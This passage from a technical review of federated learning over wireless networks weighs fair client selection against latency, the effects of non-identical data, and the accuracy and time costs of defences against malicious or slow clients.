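Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Heterogeneity-Aware Client Selection for Federated Learning in Wireless Networks*, take the opposite approach and leave out clients whose class mix differs too much from the overall mix. The server then divides bandwidth and computing effort to reduce a weighted sum of latency and energy. In simulations with 80 clients and 2 MHz of bandwidth, this gave higher accuracy than random or best-channel selection and lower latency than random or greedy bandwidth allocation. Beyond a point, using more data per round added little accuracy but still increased latency.

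These results show that allocating bandwidth well reduces latency, but they don't show how much latency fairness adds. All the clients were between 200 and 250 metres from the server, so differences in distance gave little advantage to any of them, and none of the latency comparisons included a fair scheduler.

Schedulers that directly minimise the time to reach a given accuracy can also become unfair. According to *Tail-Latency-Aware Federated Learning with Pinching Antenna* (2026), the best sampling rule can, under certain conditions, cut the participation of slow clients to the order of 1/*K*, where *K* is the number of clients. With 100 clients that is around 1%, far below the 20% that equal participation would give if 20 clients could take part in each round.

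### Why non-identical data changes the verdict

If all clients held similar data, a server would lose little accuracy by always using the fastest ones, and any fairness rule would mainly waste time. The tests above fit this, since FedCote gained nothing over random selection on identical data, and FedCGD ended level with its rivals when the classes were balanced.

Non-identical data slows training whichever clients the server chooses. In tests of *SatDL* (2026), a system for training across satellites, ten clients with non-identical data needed more than twice as many iterations as ten with identical data. When clients' data differs, leaving out the slow ones also removes information that the others cannot replace. Fair participation therefore raises final accuracy, as it did in Ozfatura and colleagues' simulation, and its main drawback is longer training time.

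Yang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Asynchronous Wireless Federated Learning with Probabilistic Client Selection*, give a formula that shows how uneven participation can cost time as well. In their system, clients train continuously and upload at different times. Their bound on the remaining error contains

$$\frac{8F}{\eta T}+92\,\eta^2L^2G^2\cdot\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\Delta_k^2$$

where *F* is how far the model starts from the best one, η the step size, *T* the number of rounds, and *L* and *G* constants of the learning problem. $\Delta_k$ is the longest gap between two uploads from client *k*. Because the gaps are squared, a few long ones outweigh many short ones.

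Suppose that 100 clients share 20 upload places per round. If every client uploads once every five rounds, the average of $\Delta_k^2$ is 25. If the 20 clients nearest the server take part in 60% of rounds and the other 80 in 10%, the average is about 81. To offset this increase in the second term, the server would have to divide the step size by 1.8, and the first term would then require 1.8 times as many rounds. The bound is a better guide to the direction of the effect than to its size, but it suggests that fair selection makes up for some of the time it adds by needing fewer rounds.

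Experiments give conflicting results on how many rounds training takes to converge. Feng and colleagues found that strict rotation converged faster than random selection on good links. Tsai, Yen and Chen (2026), in *Assessing the Impacts of Imperfect Datasets on Client Selections in Federated Learning*, compared random selection with a rule that left out clients with few classes. Ten of their 100 clients had data from only two, four or seven classes. Including these clients clearly raised accuracy. Tsai and colleagues first report that this took more rounds, but later write that it sped up convergence.

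Tsai and colleagues' result also appears to conflict with that of Yang, Zhu and colleagues, who gained accuracy by excluding clients with unusual data. But nine-tenths of the clients in Tsai and colleagues' test had ordinary data, compared with one-tenth in Yang, Zhu and colleagues' test. When most clients have unusual data, excluding the most extreme ones may still leave enough variety to cover every class.

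Fair selection stopped helping when clients' data were wrong rather than unusual. When Tsai and colleagues gave 80% of clients systematically wrong labels, random selection did much worse than using only the other 20%. A cap or rotation would have had the same problem because the mislabelled clients would still have received their full share of places. The selection method Tsai and colleagues propose gives priority to data quality when it varies greatly between clients. The method cannot distinguish wrong labels from unusual data, so it may drop fairness when fairness would help most.

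### What filters, trust checks and secured channel reports cost

Robust aggregation takes no extra radio time, because the server works on updates it has already received, but it can reduce accuracy even when nobody attacks. Yang, Shi and Li (2025), in *On the Tension between Byzantine Robustness and No-Attack Accuracy in Distributed Learning*, proved that robustness to malicious clients is in tension with accuracy when there are none, and found a similar tension with the speed of convergence. In Augello and colleagues' test on motion-sensor data, replacing the plain average with the median lowered accuracy by 8.6 points without any attacker.

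Norm clipping reduces accuracy less when honest updates are well below the limit. However, Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2025) warn in *Adaptive Gradient Clipping for Robust Federated Learning* that a fixed limit helps against some attacks but is useless or even harmful against others.

Trust-based selection can save radio time. If 30% of clients are malicious, a server that could already identify the honest ones would need only ten uploads to get ten honest updates. Drawing clients at random and filtering would take about 14 uploads, so trust-based selection would save about 30% of the upload time. With 10% malicious clients, the saving falls to 10%. These are upper limits, because a real server needs time to identify the honest clients and makes mistakes.

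Securing channel reports adds fairly little overhead. CSIsec, which hides the test sequence from eavesdroppers, loses about one decibel of signal. If the full loss applies to the download, a client with a very weak signal takes about 26% longer to receive the model and a client with a strong signal about 8% longer. The check that compares reported with measured channels adds almost no delay.

The table compares the defences' effects on accuracy and latency. The figures come from different tests or from the calculations above, so they show which effects are large but do not allow a precise ranking.

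| Measure | Time per round | Rounds needed | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tightening a cap from 0.4 to 0.3 | Under 3% change in three tests, 25% longer in one | Not measured | Up 0.4–0.5 points in three tests, down 0.2 in one |
| Random round of 20 instead of 10 | Upload time doubles if clients take turns | 3% fewer in one test | Little change |
| Skipping rounds with under eight updates | No change | About 4 times as many | Not measured |
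| Buffering to eight updates | No change | About 1.8 times as many | Not measured |
| Median instead of average | No change | Possibly more | Down 8.6 points in one test without attackers |
| Perfect trust, 30% malicious | Upload time falls by 30% | No change | Not measured |
| Attesting the training | Training takes 9–20% longer | No change | Not compared |
| Hiding the channel test sequence | Download up to 26% longer | No change | No change |

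### Tests that combine attacks with timing

Ozfatura and colleagues, Chen and colleagues, and Yang, Zhu and colleagues all measured latency in runs without malicious clients. Most attack studies report accuracy by round and do not measure how long a round takes. A defence can therefore appear to add little latency in one group of studies and to be effective in the other without anyone having tested both together.

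Park, Han and colleagues (2021) found no earlier scheme that handled both slow clients and attackers effectively, so they designed *Sageflow*, which groups updates by how late they are, filters them and gives less weight to those with high loss. *Cellular Traffic Prediction via Byzantine-robust Asynchronous Federated Learning* (2025) reports that training took longer to converge as the share of malicious clients rose. Yao and colleagues compared over-the-air schemes under attack with the total training time held fixed. *DIST-FL* reports that its defence against a dishonest server roughly doubled the time to converge. None of these tests compared a capped scheduler with random and best-channel scheduling.

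An attacker may try to slow down training instead of corrupting the model. *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* describes malicious clients that pause their training or slow their processors, which takes only a small change to the training script. If 10 of 100 clients do this, a server that picks 20 at random each round and waits for all of them would be delayed in about 90% of rounds.

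A deadline limits the delay, but the server then loses about two of its 20 updates per round. A short deadline also shuts out honest clients at the edge of the cell, whose uploads can take a thousand times as long as those of clients 50 metres from the base station. If the server guarantees these clients a place, it has to wait for them, and it must wait just as long for an attacker that pretends to be one.
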